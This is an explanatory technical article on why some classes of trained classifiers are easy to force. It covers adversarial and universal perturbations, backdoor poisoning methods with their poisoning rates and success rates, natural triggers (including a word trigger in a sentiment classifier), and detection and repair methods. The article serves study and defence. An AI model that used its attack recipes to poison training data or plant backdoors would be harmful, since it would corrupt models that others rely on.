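# Why some classes in trained classifiers are brittle: backdoors and adversarial perturbations

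## What does it mean for one class of a classifier to be brittle?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier, for example, takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its labels mostly match those of the examples.

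A network that does well on new photographs can still fail badly when someone deliberately alters a photograph. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces an effective method for finding such alterations in neural networks to 2013. It dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. In this kind of attack, the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that a chosen pattern will later control the label.

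A class is brittle if its own inputs are unusually easy to push out of it, or if other inputs are unusually easy to push into it. Often the weakness is mainly in one direction. Someone may have poisoned the training data, or the network may have learned a strong pattern from clean data. The class may also lie close to its neighbours, which makes it vulnerable to ordinary attacks on single images. Some networks also favour one class when the input is noise or an unfamiliar object. These cases can look alike from the outside, but identifying the cause matters because sabotage calls for a different response from an accident of training.

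### From an input to a label

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, divide a classifying network into two parts. All the layers but the last turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), the feature vector. The last layer holds a weight vector w_c and a single number b_c, the bias, for each class c. From these it computes one raw score per class, the logit:

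z_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c

The product w_c · h(x) is large when the feature vector is long and points the same way as w_c. The bias adds the same amount to class c's logit for every input. The network's label is the class with the largest logit, f(x) = argmax_c z_c(x). Software usually also turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which leaves their order unchanged.

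The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs, or of all feature vectors, that the classifier assigns to it. Two regions meet where two logits tie. In feature space that boundary is flat, because the last layer is linear, and each region is therefore a polyhedron with flat faces. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the distance from a point in the region of class j to its boundary with class k:

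distance = (z_j − z_k) / ‖w_j − w_k‖

The numerator is class j's lead, and the denominator is the rate at which that lead shrinks as the point moves straight towards the boundary. In pixel space, the same regions have curved boundaries because the earlier layers stretch some directions and squeeze others. A short step in feature space may therefore correspond to a long step in pixel space, or the reverse.

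### Three classes in the plane

Suppose the feature vectors have two coordinates, all biases are zero, and there are three classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Trained networks can approach this arrangement. Papyan and colleagues trained three network designs on seven image datasets with equal numbers of examples per class, and continued well after the training error reached zero. The weight vectors moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between each pair for C classes, which gives 120 degrees for three classes. The features of each class also gathered around a point in the direction of its weight vector, so w₁ can stand for the features of a typical class 1 input.

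A point at w₁ has logits 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so its logit for class 1 is 1.5 higher than its logit for class 3. The distance between w₁ and w₃ is 1.73, so the point lies 1.5 / 1.73 = 0.87 from the boundary with class 3. By symmetry, the distance is the same for every class and every neighbour. The three regions are identical wedges that meet at the origin, so no class is more brittle than another.

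If the bias of class 3 rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the logit of class 3 at w₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.1, the lead of class 1 falls to 0.9, and the distance from w₁ to the boundary falls to 0.52. The distance from w₃ to the same boundary grows by the same amount, to 1.21. The origin, where all three classes used to tie, now belongs to class 3, as does every point within 0.35 of it. It now takes a smaller change to push a typical input into class 3 and a larger one to push it out. The classifier still labels the typical point of each class correctly, so an accuracy test on ordinary inputs might not reveal the problem. The boundary doesn't reach w₁ until the bias is 1.5.

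Doubling the length of w₃, with the bias back at zero, also makes class 3 easier to enter and harder to leave than it was at the start. A point at w₁ is then 0.76 from the boundary with class 3, and a point at the old position of w₃ is 0.94 from the boundary with class 1. Both changes make class 3 brittle in the same direction, but they affect the network's response to noise differently. With the longer w₃, the origin is again a three-way tie, and faint noise scattered evenly around it lands in class 3 about 39% of the time. With the raised bias, noise that stays within 0.35 of the origin always lands in class 3.

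### Easy to leave and easy to enter

The two senses need separate measures. Fix a limit ε on the size of a change. Then

Leave(s) = share of inputs x of class s for which some r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + r) ≠ s

Enter(t) = share of inputs x of other classes for which some r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + r) = t

Here s is the source class, which the input belongs to before it is altered, and t is the target class, the wrong class the classifier assigns it to afterward. Both measures fit in a grid with a row for each source class and a column for each target class. Each row shows how easily inputs leave a class, and each column shows how easily they enter one.

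In the plane, the two senses of brittleness moved in opposite directions, because sliding a boundary takes room from one class and gives it to another. Experiments on real networks have found every combination of the two, so a single number per class isn't enough. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier that brightens two pixels at a time until the network outputs the digit the attacker chose. Images of 1 and 7 were easy to turn into other digits, but other digits were very hard to turn into a 1 or 7. The reverse was true of 0 and 8, and 9 was easy in both directions. The attack succeeded in about 97% of 90,000 attempts on test images, so the differences between digits are in the few failures and in the number of pixels changed. They may also be partly due to the attack method, which can only add ink and so may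 struggle to produce a thin stroke like a 1.

A much weaker attack gives less extreme results. In *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), the attacker may change one pixel of a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten classes. On each of three networks, it was about as easy to push images out of most classes as into them. "Ship" was an exception on one network, where its images were easy to push out but few others could be pushed in. The paper tentatively suggests that a class's region may be long and thin, so that its own images lie close to an edge while the region is a small target for images from other classes. The exceptions differed between networks, which suggests that they depend on the particular trained model rather than on anything inherent in ships. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), which also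 uses one-pixel attacks, adds the remaining combination, a class on one network that was hard to push images either out of or into.

Classes can differ greatly in how easily an attack pushes images into them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a targeted attack against five networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attack pushed images into "bicycle" between 85% and 96% of the time, but into "road" only between 15% and 27% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to classes like "road" depending on features, such as colour, that a small perturbation cannot easily reproduce.

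The distinction matters in medicine, where a false alarm and a missed disease have different consequences. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) covers a diagnostic model with three classes. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 78% to 42% on normal patients, from 100% to 72% on COVID-19, and from 90% to 70% on other pneumonia. Other pneumonia lost the least accuracy, but it was also the class where errors collected, with 24 normal patients and 13 COVID-19 patients misclassified as having it. The attack may not have caused all 24 errors on normal patients, since the model already misclassified 22% of normal patients before the attack.

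*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful attack in three ways. The classifier's label for the altered input may differ from its label for the original, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original. These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is small, but they differ more for a class that the model handles badly. For this reason, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) warns against reading a class's attack success rate without its frequency and its accuracy on clean data. A low rate does not prove that a class is robust if the class is rare or the model barely recognises it.

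Brittleness is also comparative. A class is brittle if it is easier to push images into than the other classes of the same model, under the same limit on the size of the change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the resolution of the same images and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. Forcing one chosen wrong label took only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and the gap narrowed at higher resolution. An attacker can therefore push an image into nearly any class of a standard high-resolution classifier with a small change, so an absolute standard would count nearly all of its classes as brittle.

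### The changes and inputs that expose a brittle class

A single-input perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes for one particular input. In its minimal form it is the solution r of

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

A targeted version replaces the condition with f(x + r) = t. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is a straight step to the nearest boundary. For the point at w₁ with the raised bias, this step has length 0.52 and points toward class 3. DeepFool extends this to deep networks by treating the network as linear around the current point, stepping to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was about 0.2% as long as the image vector. Many attacks instead limit the size of the perturbation and look for any error within that limit. *VoteAlign*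 (2026), for instance, allows each pixel value to change by at most 3/255 of its full range.

A universal perturbation is one fixed vector v that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, impose two conditions:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

ξ limits the size of the change, and the probability in the second condition is the fooling rate. With a limit of 10 on pixel values that run to about 250, single vectors changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images on six networks. Neither condition requires a target class, although the altered images tend to receive one of a few dominant labels.

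A trigger is a fixed pattern or transformation that sends most inputs carrying it to one target class. For a pattern placed on an image, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use a formula that applies pixel by pixel:

x' = (1 − m) x + m · d

The pattern d holds the new colours, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1, leaves it unchanged where m is 0, and blends with it for values in between. One of the triggers in their experiments is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a digit image, so its mask has sixteen ones and zeros everywhere else. Unlike the perturbations above, a trigger may be easy to see. A backdoor is planted if someone deliberately made the model respond to the trigger, usually by stamping the pattern on some training images and relabelling them as the target class. A backdoor is natural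 if a model trained normally on clean data responds to some pattern in the same way.

A backdoor may work only on inputs from some classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, 2019) describes attacks whose trigger makes the classifier assign inputs from a particular source class to a target class. Its detection method therefore searches for the smallest effective pattern for every pair of source and target classes.

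Random probes start from no real input at all. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), a tester draws vectors u₁, …, u_N whose coordinates are random numbers between 0 and 1, feeds them straight to the last layers of the network, and averages the probability that each class receives:

r_c = (1/N) Σ_n p_c(u_n)

An unusually high r_c marks a class that the last layers favour when the features mean nothing.

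An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a photograph of an object that belongs to none of the classes. No label is correct for it, but the argmax rule still returns one, sometimes with high confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces images that are meaningless to people but that networks assign to a class with at least 99.6% confidence. *SPOOF* (2025) tests such artificial images against each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. These images are made deliberately, but a user can also submit an unfamiliar photograph without intending any harm.

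These cases differ largely in who acts and when. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the adversarial attacker, who leaves the model alone and computes a new change for each input, with the backdoor attacker, who alters the model and reuses one trigger. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

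| | Who makes the change or input? | When? | Does one change serve many inputs? | Is a target class fixed? | Does it need tampered training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-input perturbation | An attacker | After training, anew for each input | No | Only in targeted attacks | No |
| Universal perturbation | An attacker | After training, once | Yes | Not by definition | No |
| Trigger of a planted backdoor | An attacker | Before or during training, then again in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
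| Trigger of a natural backdoor | Anyone who searches for it | After training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random probe | A tester | After training | There is no original input to change | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution input | An ordinary user, or an attacker who builds one | In use | There is no original input to change | Only if an attacker picks one | No |

An auditor who receives a finished network wants to know the entry in the last column but usually has no record of it. Suppose the auditor measures the three-class network and finds the distances 0.52 and 1.21. Either poisoning or honest training could have produced these distances. To tell which did, the auditor needs another measurement that differs between the two cases, just as noise distinguished the raised bias from the lengthened weight vector.

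### Success rates and false alarms

The usual measure of a trigger's strength is its attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to the target class:

attack success rate = (altered inputs with f(x') = t) / (all altered inputs)

Wang and colleagues' poisoned digit reader had an attack success rate of 99.9%. Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.5%, compared with 98.9% for a model trained on clean data. The attack success rate counts only inputs classified as the target class, so it is stricter than the fooling rate, which counts any change of label. A universal perturbation that scatters images over hundreds of wrong classes can have a fooling rate of 90% but a negligible attack success rate for each class. Inputs that already belong to the target class should be excluded, since they would count as successes even without a trigger.

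Detectors have two rates of their own. Jin and colleagues define them for an input-level detector, which judges whether one input to a running model has been tampered with:

true positive rate = (tampered inputs flagged) / (all tampered inputs)

false positive rate = (clean inputs flagged) / (all clean inputs)

For a model-level detector, which checks whether a trained model contains a planted backdoor, the same rates are fractions of models instead of inputs. Both kinds of detector typically produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more tampering but also wrongly flags more clean cases, so neither rate means much without the other. The rates also depend on which cases are counted. VoteAlign computes its detection rate only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it,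 which excludes failed attacks. If a model-level detector flags a natural backdoor, the flag counts as a false positive even though the trigger works, because nobody planted the backdoor.

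## How does poisoned training data make one class easy to enter?

An attacker who can change some of a classifier's training images can train it to treat a chosen pattern as evidence for a chosen class, whatever else an image shows.

### From a stamped image to a shortcut

In BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, the attacker picks a small patch and a target class, such as "bird". The attacker stamps the patch on a random selection of training images and relabels them "bird", even if they show ships or dogs. Someone then trains a network on the whole collection in the usual way, perhaps without knowing about the tampering. The attacker can later stamp the same patch on a new photograph, and the network will probably label it "bird".

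Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, carried out this attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a widely used image network. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. The trained network assigned 100% of stamped test images to the target class and labelled 94.10% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.83% for the same network trained on clean data. Poisoning 0.5% of the images, about 250 of them, also succeeded 100% of the time. When 20% of the images were poisoned, clean accuracy fell to 92.70%, probably because fewer correct examples were left to learn from.

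The network learns the patch so readily because of how training weighs its examples. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the images a network currently gets wrong have the most influence on its weights. The usual training loss for an image with label t is −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the network gives to that label. For an image with feature vector h, one training step of size η changes the weight vector of class t as follows:

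w_t ← w_t + η (1 − p_t) h

When a photograph of a ship is stamped with the patch and labelled "bird", its p_t starts near 0, so its gradient at the "bird" logit is close to the maximum size. The gradient from a real bird that the network already recognises with p_t = 0.99 is about a hundredth as large. The patch is the only thing that all the mislabelled ships and dogs share, so the network can lower the loss on all of them by learning that the patch means "bird", without memorising each image separately. Learning this barely raises the loss on clean images, because they don't contain the patch.

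### The shortcut in the last layer

Let h be the feature vector of a clean image and d the change that the trigger makes to it, so that the triggered image has features h + d. As *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* sets out, the lead of the target class t over another class j is then

z_t − z_j = (w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · d + (b_t − b_j)

A clean image has no d. If the network correctly assigns it to class j, the first and last terms add up to a negative number. The trigger reverses that result if

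(w_t − w_j) · d > (w_j − w_t) · h + (b_j − b_t)

The right-hand side is class j's logit lead over the target class before the trigger was added. For the classifier to assign the triggered image to the target class, the target's logit must be higher than every other class's.

The left-hand side contains w_t · d, which equals ‖w_t‖ ‖d‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the target's weight vector and the trigger's displacement. Training can therefore make the trigger more effective by lengthening w_t, turning it towards d, or changing the earlier layers so that d is larger or better aligned with w_t. It can also raise the bias b_t.

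We can calculate the effect of these changes in the three-class network in the plane. Take class 3 as the target and a typical class 1 image with features at w₁, where class 1 leads class 3 by 1.5. Suppose the trigger makes the earlier layers move the features a distance k in the direction of w₃. The logit of class 3 becomes −0.5 + k and that of class 1 becomes 1 − 0.5k, so the trigger works once k exceeds 1. Doubling the length of w₃ lowers that threshold to 0.8. Raising the bias of class 3 to 0.6, with w₃ at its original length, lowers it to 0.6.

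A longer weight vector or a higher bias does not create a backdoor by itself. A higher bias raises the target's logit equally on clean and triggered images. Lengthening w₃ does not strengthen the trigger's effect on the logit if the trigger's displacement d is at right angles to w₃, because the cosine is then zero. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection* cites earlier findings that trigger displacements tend to be nearly at right angles to clean features. In that case, training must either turn the weight vector toward d or change the earlier layers to redirect d.

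Turning a class's weight vector can redirect triggered images to that class without affecting clean ones. Suppose the feature space has a third coordinate, u, which is 0 for every clean image and 1 for every triggered one. Before poisoning, all three weight vectors have a 0 in this coordinate, so the trigger has no effect. Poisoned training then changes w₃ to (−0.5, −0.87, 2). A triggered class 1 image now gets a class 3 logit of −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which beats its class 1 logit of 1. Triggered class 2 images are also classified as class 3. Clean images keep the same logits, so no accuracy test on clean images could detect the change.

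The training rule tends to produce this result because each stamped image labelled as class 3 adds a multiple of h + d to w₃. Clean images of the other classes subtract multiples of their own features from w₃, which cancels much of the h part but leaves the d part in place, since those images contain no d.

The target's decision region grows as a side effect. Any feature vector with a positive u now gets an extra 2u on its class 3 logit. At u = 0.3, this is the same as raising the bias to 0.6, and beyond u = 0.75, class 3 includes even typical points of the other two classes. Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If u comes out of a ReLU, it can't be negative, so class 3 gains space without losing any. The distance from a typical clean class 1 image to the class 3 region falls from 0.87 to 0.57, while a typical class 3 image is as far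 from the edge of its region as before.

Poisoning tends to enlarge the target class's region in feature space, but it doesn't always. If the earlier layers alone move triggered images more than one unit towards w₃, the last layer can keep its three equal wedges. The target's region then grows only in pixel space, where more images map to the same features. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection* reports that the changes in the last layer vary with the dataset, the network and the attack, so its method tests the layer's response to random probes instead of inspecting any one weight statistic.

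### A flat region in pixel space

Wang, Zhai and colleagues describe the region that poisoning adds to the target class in terms of pixels. A patch sets some pixels to fixed values and leaves the others unchanged. In an image with only three pixel values (x, y, z), a trigger that sets z to a fixed value z_t moves every image onto the plane z = z_t. If the trigger always works, the classifier must assign the whole plane to the target class.

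Their theorem generalises this, assuming that the trigger works on every possible input and that no other trigger works. The triggered inputs then fill exactly one flat set, which the paper calls a hyperplane, and the network assigns all of it to the target class. The set is very large, since a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image fixes 27 of the 3,072 colour values and leaves the other 3,045 free.

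Much of this follows from the definition of stamping a patch, and the paper acknowledges that real attacks meet neither condition exactly. The paper also tests small networks trained on points in a plane that formed five clusters, with one coordinate value as the trigger. As the poisoned share of the data grew, the region that the networks assigned to the target class came closer to a straight band around that value.

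The paper also proposes an explanation for how a network forms such a flat region. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a unit whose input stays positive behaves like a linear function. In a poisoned ResNet18, the units that carried the backdoor received mostly positive inputs when the trigger was present, but not when it was absent. The units of a clean model did not show this pattern either. The training method used here confines the backdoor to certain units, which may make the effect unusually clear, but the paper reports the same tendency in other networks and layers.

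They then used this idea to build a defence that, during training, resets units that behave almost linearly and discards the images that activate them most unusually. It reduced the average success rate of their planted attacks from 93.34% to 1.91%. It failed against a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers about 39% of a CIFAR-10 image and still succeeded 99.82% of the time. Linearity therefore helps identify many patch backdoors but does not fully account for them.

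### Broken symmetry

Papyan and colleagues use the term "neural collapse" for the symmetry that appears after long training, when the weight vectors have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, and each class's features gather around one point. A backdoor favours one class over the others, so it should disturb this symmetry. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, tested this by training networks on clean and poisoned versions of three image datasets ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). One measure was how much the weight vectors varied in length, as a share of their average length. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.9% for a clean model, 1.7% with 1% of the data poisoned, and 5.3% with 5% poisoned. On a dataset of German traffic signs it rose from 18% for a clean model to 28% with 20% poisoned.

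Other measures changed less. The angles between weight vectors on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 the features clustered about as tightly in poisoned models as in clean ones. The clean traffic-sign model was far less symmetrical than the most heavily poisoned CIFAR-100 model, so an auditor with no clean counterpart to compare could not conclude from a network's uneven weights that someone had poisoned it.

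Gu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the target's weight vector was consistently shorter than the others, so these backdoors didn't depend on a long weight vector. This is surprising, because lengthening the vector is an obvious way to help a trigger. One possible reason is that the target class now contains both real members and images from other classes stamped with the trigger, and the average of two separate groups of features lies closer to the centre than either group does.

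In another experiment, they fixed the last layer's weights in the perfectly symmetrical arrangement before poisoned training began, so training could not change their lengths or directions. The attack still succeeded 90.65% of the time, compared with 95.06% in the ordinary poisoned model. A trigger that works nine times in ten is still a serious weakness, so the result is stronger evidence that a backdoor can work despite the symmetry than for their interpretation, that the lower figure suggests backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible. The earlier layers must have learned to move triggered images towards the target, as in the three-class example with an unaltered last layer.

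### One direction that carries the backdoor

If a trigger works by adding roughly the same displacement d to every image, removing d should disable the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of layers, and an extra summary token collects the information that the last layer uses to choose a label.

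The researchers took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference between their internal activations at a given layer. This average is an estimate of d at that layer. They scaled it to length 1, called it r, and edited the matrices that write into the network's internal state:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The edited matrices can no longer write anything in the direction r. Across 33 poisoned models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images that received their correct label rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the triggers, which distort the image.

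They also changed the activations directly, without changing the weights. Adding the direction to every token of clean images sent 93.7% of those images to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images returned 53.8% to their original class. The direction can therefore switch the backdoor on as well as off, which is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between activations and labels.

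Triggers made of faint patterns spread over the whole image reach the summary token in earlier layers than fixed patches do. One proposed explanation is that each token can detect a faint pattern separately, whereas a patch requires the network to recognise something in a particular place.

The averages cover only models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. The edit was also less effective against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. On CIFAR-100, that attack's success rate stayed well above 5%, while the edit reduced every other attack's rate to 5% or less. Finding r also requires the trigger, which a real auditor would not have, so the experiment explains how a known backdoor works but doesn't give a way to find an unknown one.

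### Other ways into the same region

Whether a trigger succeeds depends only on the displacement d, not on which pixels produce it. A ResNet18 reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so many different changes to the pixels can have nearly the same effect on the features. This suggests that patterns other than the planted one can activate the same backdoor.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They first estimated the average displacement the trigger causes in the features of a poisoned ResNet18, then moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The target class's average probability rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of that displacement, and to nearly 100% after all of it. They then searched for small changes to each image that would raise the target's probability and move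 the features in the same direction.

These "alternative triggers" still worked after repairs that had disabled the planted one. Two published repair methods reduced the planted trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, where random guessing would give 10%. Triggers found by a new search on the repaired models succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender has to remove the vulnerable region, because disabling one trigger can leave the rest of the region vulnerable.

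The experiment doesn't fully establish that the surviving weakness is the backdoor. The search computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas a trigger is usually one fixed pattern. Small perturbations can also push images into a chosen class of an ordinary classifier, and the researchers report no targeted search on clean models for comparison, so some of the 63% to 87% might have been possible without any poisoning. The new perturbations did align with the backdoor direction more closely than those from a standard targeted attack, but the search explicitly rewarded that alignment.

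The paper's theoretical argument has a similar limit. It presents alternative triggers as an inevitable result of backdoor training, but it assumes that most triggered images move in nearly the same direction and that the last layer responds strongly to that direction. A single alternative pattern that worked on most images would be much stronger evidence, but the paper leaves the search for one to future work.

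Even so, the finding limits what the vision transformer results show. The fall from 97.7% to 6.7% is for the planted trigger alone, and it doesn't show how hard it would be to push the edited models into the target class by other means. The finding also conflicts with the theorem about flat regions, which assumes that no other trigger works.

### Attacks that don't produce one brittle class

The standard patch attack causes images from every class to be classified as the target class. In a grid with source classes as rows and target classes as columns, it fills one column. Other attacks fill different patterns of cells.

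An attacker may want a classifier to mislabel images from only one source class. Xiang added 1,000 altered photographs of cars, labelled "truck", to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The classifier then labelled 99.3% of car images "truck" when four pixels were changed, and 95.9% when a faint pattern was added over the whole image. Accuracy on clean images was about 91.5%, compared with 91% without poisoning. The attack was meant to cause only the car-to-truck error, so an average over all source classes could badly understate its effect.

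Xiang observed that a poisoned network can generalise its backdoor to other source classes, and called the effect "collateral damage". The last-layer condition suggests why. The poisoned data include cars with the pattern labelled "truck" but no cats with the pattern labelled "cat", so nothing in training discourages the simpler rule that the pattern means "truck". If the pattern adds the same d to a cat image, the outcome depends on how far "cat" was ahead of "truck" without the pattern. The backdoor should therefore affect classes that already lie close to the target the most.

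In an all-to-all attack, one trigger sends each source class to its own target class. Suppose that it moves every class to the next one in a cycle. Each column of the grid then has one vulnerable cell, and no class is easier to enter than the others. A constant displacement can't produce this result. For each class i, the trigger would have to satisfy

(w_{i+1} − w_i) · d > the lead of class i over class i + 1

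The left-hand sides add up to zero around the whole cycle, because each weight vector appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The leads on the right are all positive, so their sum is too. The conditions therefore can't all hold for the same d, and the displacement has to depend on what the image shows.

This agrees with the explanation from Wang, Zhai and colleagues that the network must first recognise the original class and then convert it into the corresponding target. This task is harder to learn than an attack with a single target. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 92.00% of the time, compared with 100% for a single target. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it succeeded 59.75% of the time, compared with 99.07% for a single target.

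Clean-label poisoning still aims at one target class, but every poisoned image carries a label that looks right to a person. Turner and colleagues found that stamping the patch only on images that already belong to the target class barely works. Even with 25% poisoning, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The network can recognise a stamped bird as a bird from its content, so p_t is already high and the image has little influence on the weights. When Turner's group made the content harder for a network to recognise, while keeping the label believable, the network relied on the patch and the attack succeeded. Wang, Zhai and colleagues measured success rates from 83% to 99% for a clean-label attack on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Checking the training data for wrong labels therefore can't rule out a backdoor.

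The most extreme case makes every class a target. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own trigger, a grid of 30 black or white squares. Classes with similar features in a separate, already trained network got similar grids. Poisoning 2,000 images, two per class and about 0.15% of the training data, gave an average success rate of 80.1% over all 1,000 targets. Poisoning 5,000 images raised it to 95.5%. Accuracy on clean images matched that of a model trained on clean data.

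The shared squares make so few images sufficient. When Schneider and colleagues used unrelated random patterns instead, the success rate was 0.1% with 2,000 poisoned images, 2.1% with 5,000 and 100% with 8,000. With 12,000 poisoned images, the method with shared squares achieved 91.75% on a dataset of 4,000 classes but only 47.31% on one of 6,000. Blending the code faintly over the whole image, instead of stamping it on a corner, gave a success rate of only 0.4% with 2,000 poisoned ImageNet images.

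With a universal backdoor, a test that looks for one class that is easier to enter than the rest may find none. Such a backdoor also makes a single important class harder to protect. In one experiment, researchers kept one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As they added more to the 900, the backdoor's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%.

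## Why can one pattern force a class in a model that nobody poisoned?

A network trained only on clean data can still assign most images to one class if someone adds the right pattern to them. Nobody trained the network to respond to this pattern, so an attacker has to search for it.

### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each of their universal perturbations by adding up many single-input perturbations. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set of training images, and then repeats these steps:

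1. Take the next image x. If f(x + v) already differs from f(x), move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change r for which f(x + v + r) ≠ f(x).
3. Add r to v. If v now exceeds the size limit ξ, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.
4. After the last image, stop if v changes the labels of enough images. If not, go through the set again.

The algorithm used 10,000 images, about ten per class. Even with 500 images, one for every two classes, it found a vector that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of unseen photographs. Vectors computed for one network also changed between 39% and 74% of labels on other networks. A single network has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the images produced vectors that pointed in very different directions, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two of the five compared.

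The algorithm doesn't target a particular class, but the model assigns the altered images mostly to a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j if the model labeled most altered images of class i as class j. The graph split into separate groups of classes, and most arrows within a group pointed to the same dominant label.

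"Universal adversarial perturbations" hypothesizes that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, but it doesn't measure the regions. Large regions aren't necessary for the effect. Suppose that v moves the features of every image by roughly the same displacement d. The logit of each class c then changes by roughly w_c · d whatever the image shows, so the class whose logit increases most tends to collect images from all the others. In the three-class network in the plane, the regions are the same size, yet a large enough displacement along w₃ makes class 3 dominant, and one along w₁ makes class 1 dominant. If region size is the main cause, the same labels should dominate whichever perturbation the algorithm finds, whereas the dominant labels should change with the perturbation if direction matters more.

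Training on the perturbations removes only part of the weakness. In one experiment, researchers computed ten perturbations for a network and trained it for five more rounds, adding one of the ten to about half the images. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before the extra training.

### Triggers in downloaded models

A natural trigger has to send images to one chosen class, which a universal perturbation does not have to do. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and 2 models that analyse computer code. They looked for the same kinds of trigger that 20 published backdoor attacks plant.

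For image classifiers, they chose a target class t and adjusted a trigger g to minimise

average of −log p_t(g(x)) + λ k (size(g) / β)^b

The first term is small when the model gives the target class a high probability on altered images. The second term penalises the trigger's size. In it, β is the largest size allowed, λ and k set the weight of the penalty, and b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply near the limit. For a patch, size is the number of pixels changed, and for a colour filter, it is the change in the features computed by a separate network. The researchers counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. Most searches used 100 images for CIFAR-10 models or 300 for ImageNet models, and the researchers then tested the trigger on the full test set.

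They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch they chose for comparison, in another ImageNet model, covered 4.6%. The best patches for each of 20 CIFAR-10 models had an average success rate of 88% and a minimum of 76%. Language models had similar weaknesses. Inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment classifier's prediction on 90% of test film reviews. The word expresses no opinion, so the classifier had presumably learned an association from its training reviews.

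Three older scanners found 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors in the same collection. All of these used patches as triggers, but the new search also covered changes to the whole image, so much of the difference in counts comes from the wider range of triggers.

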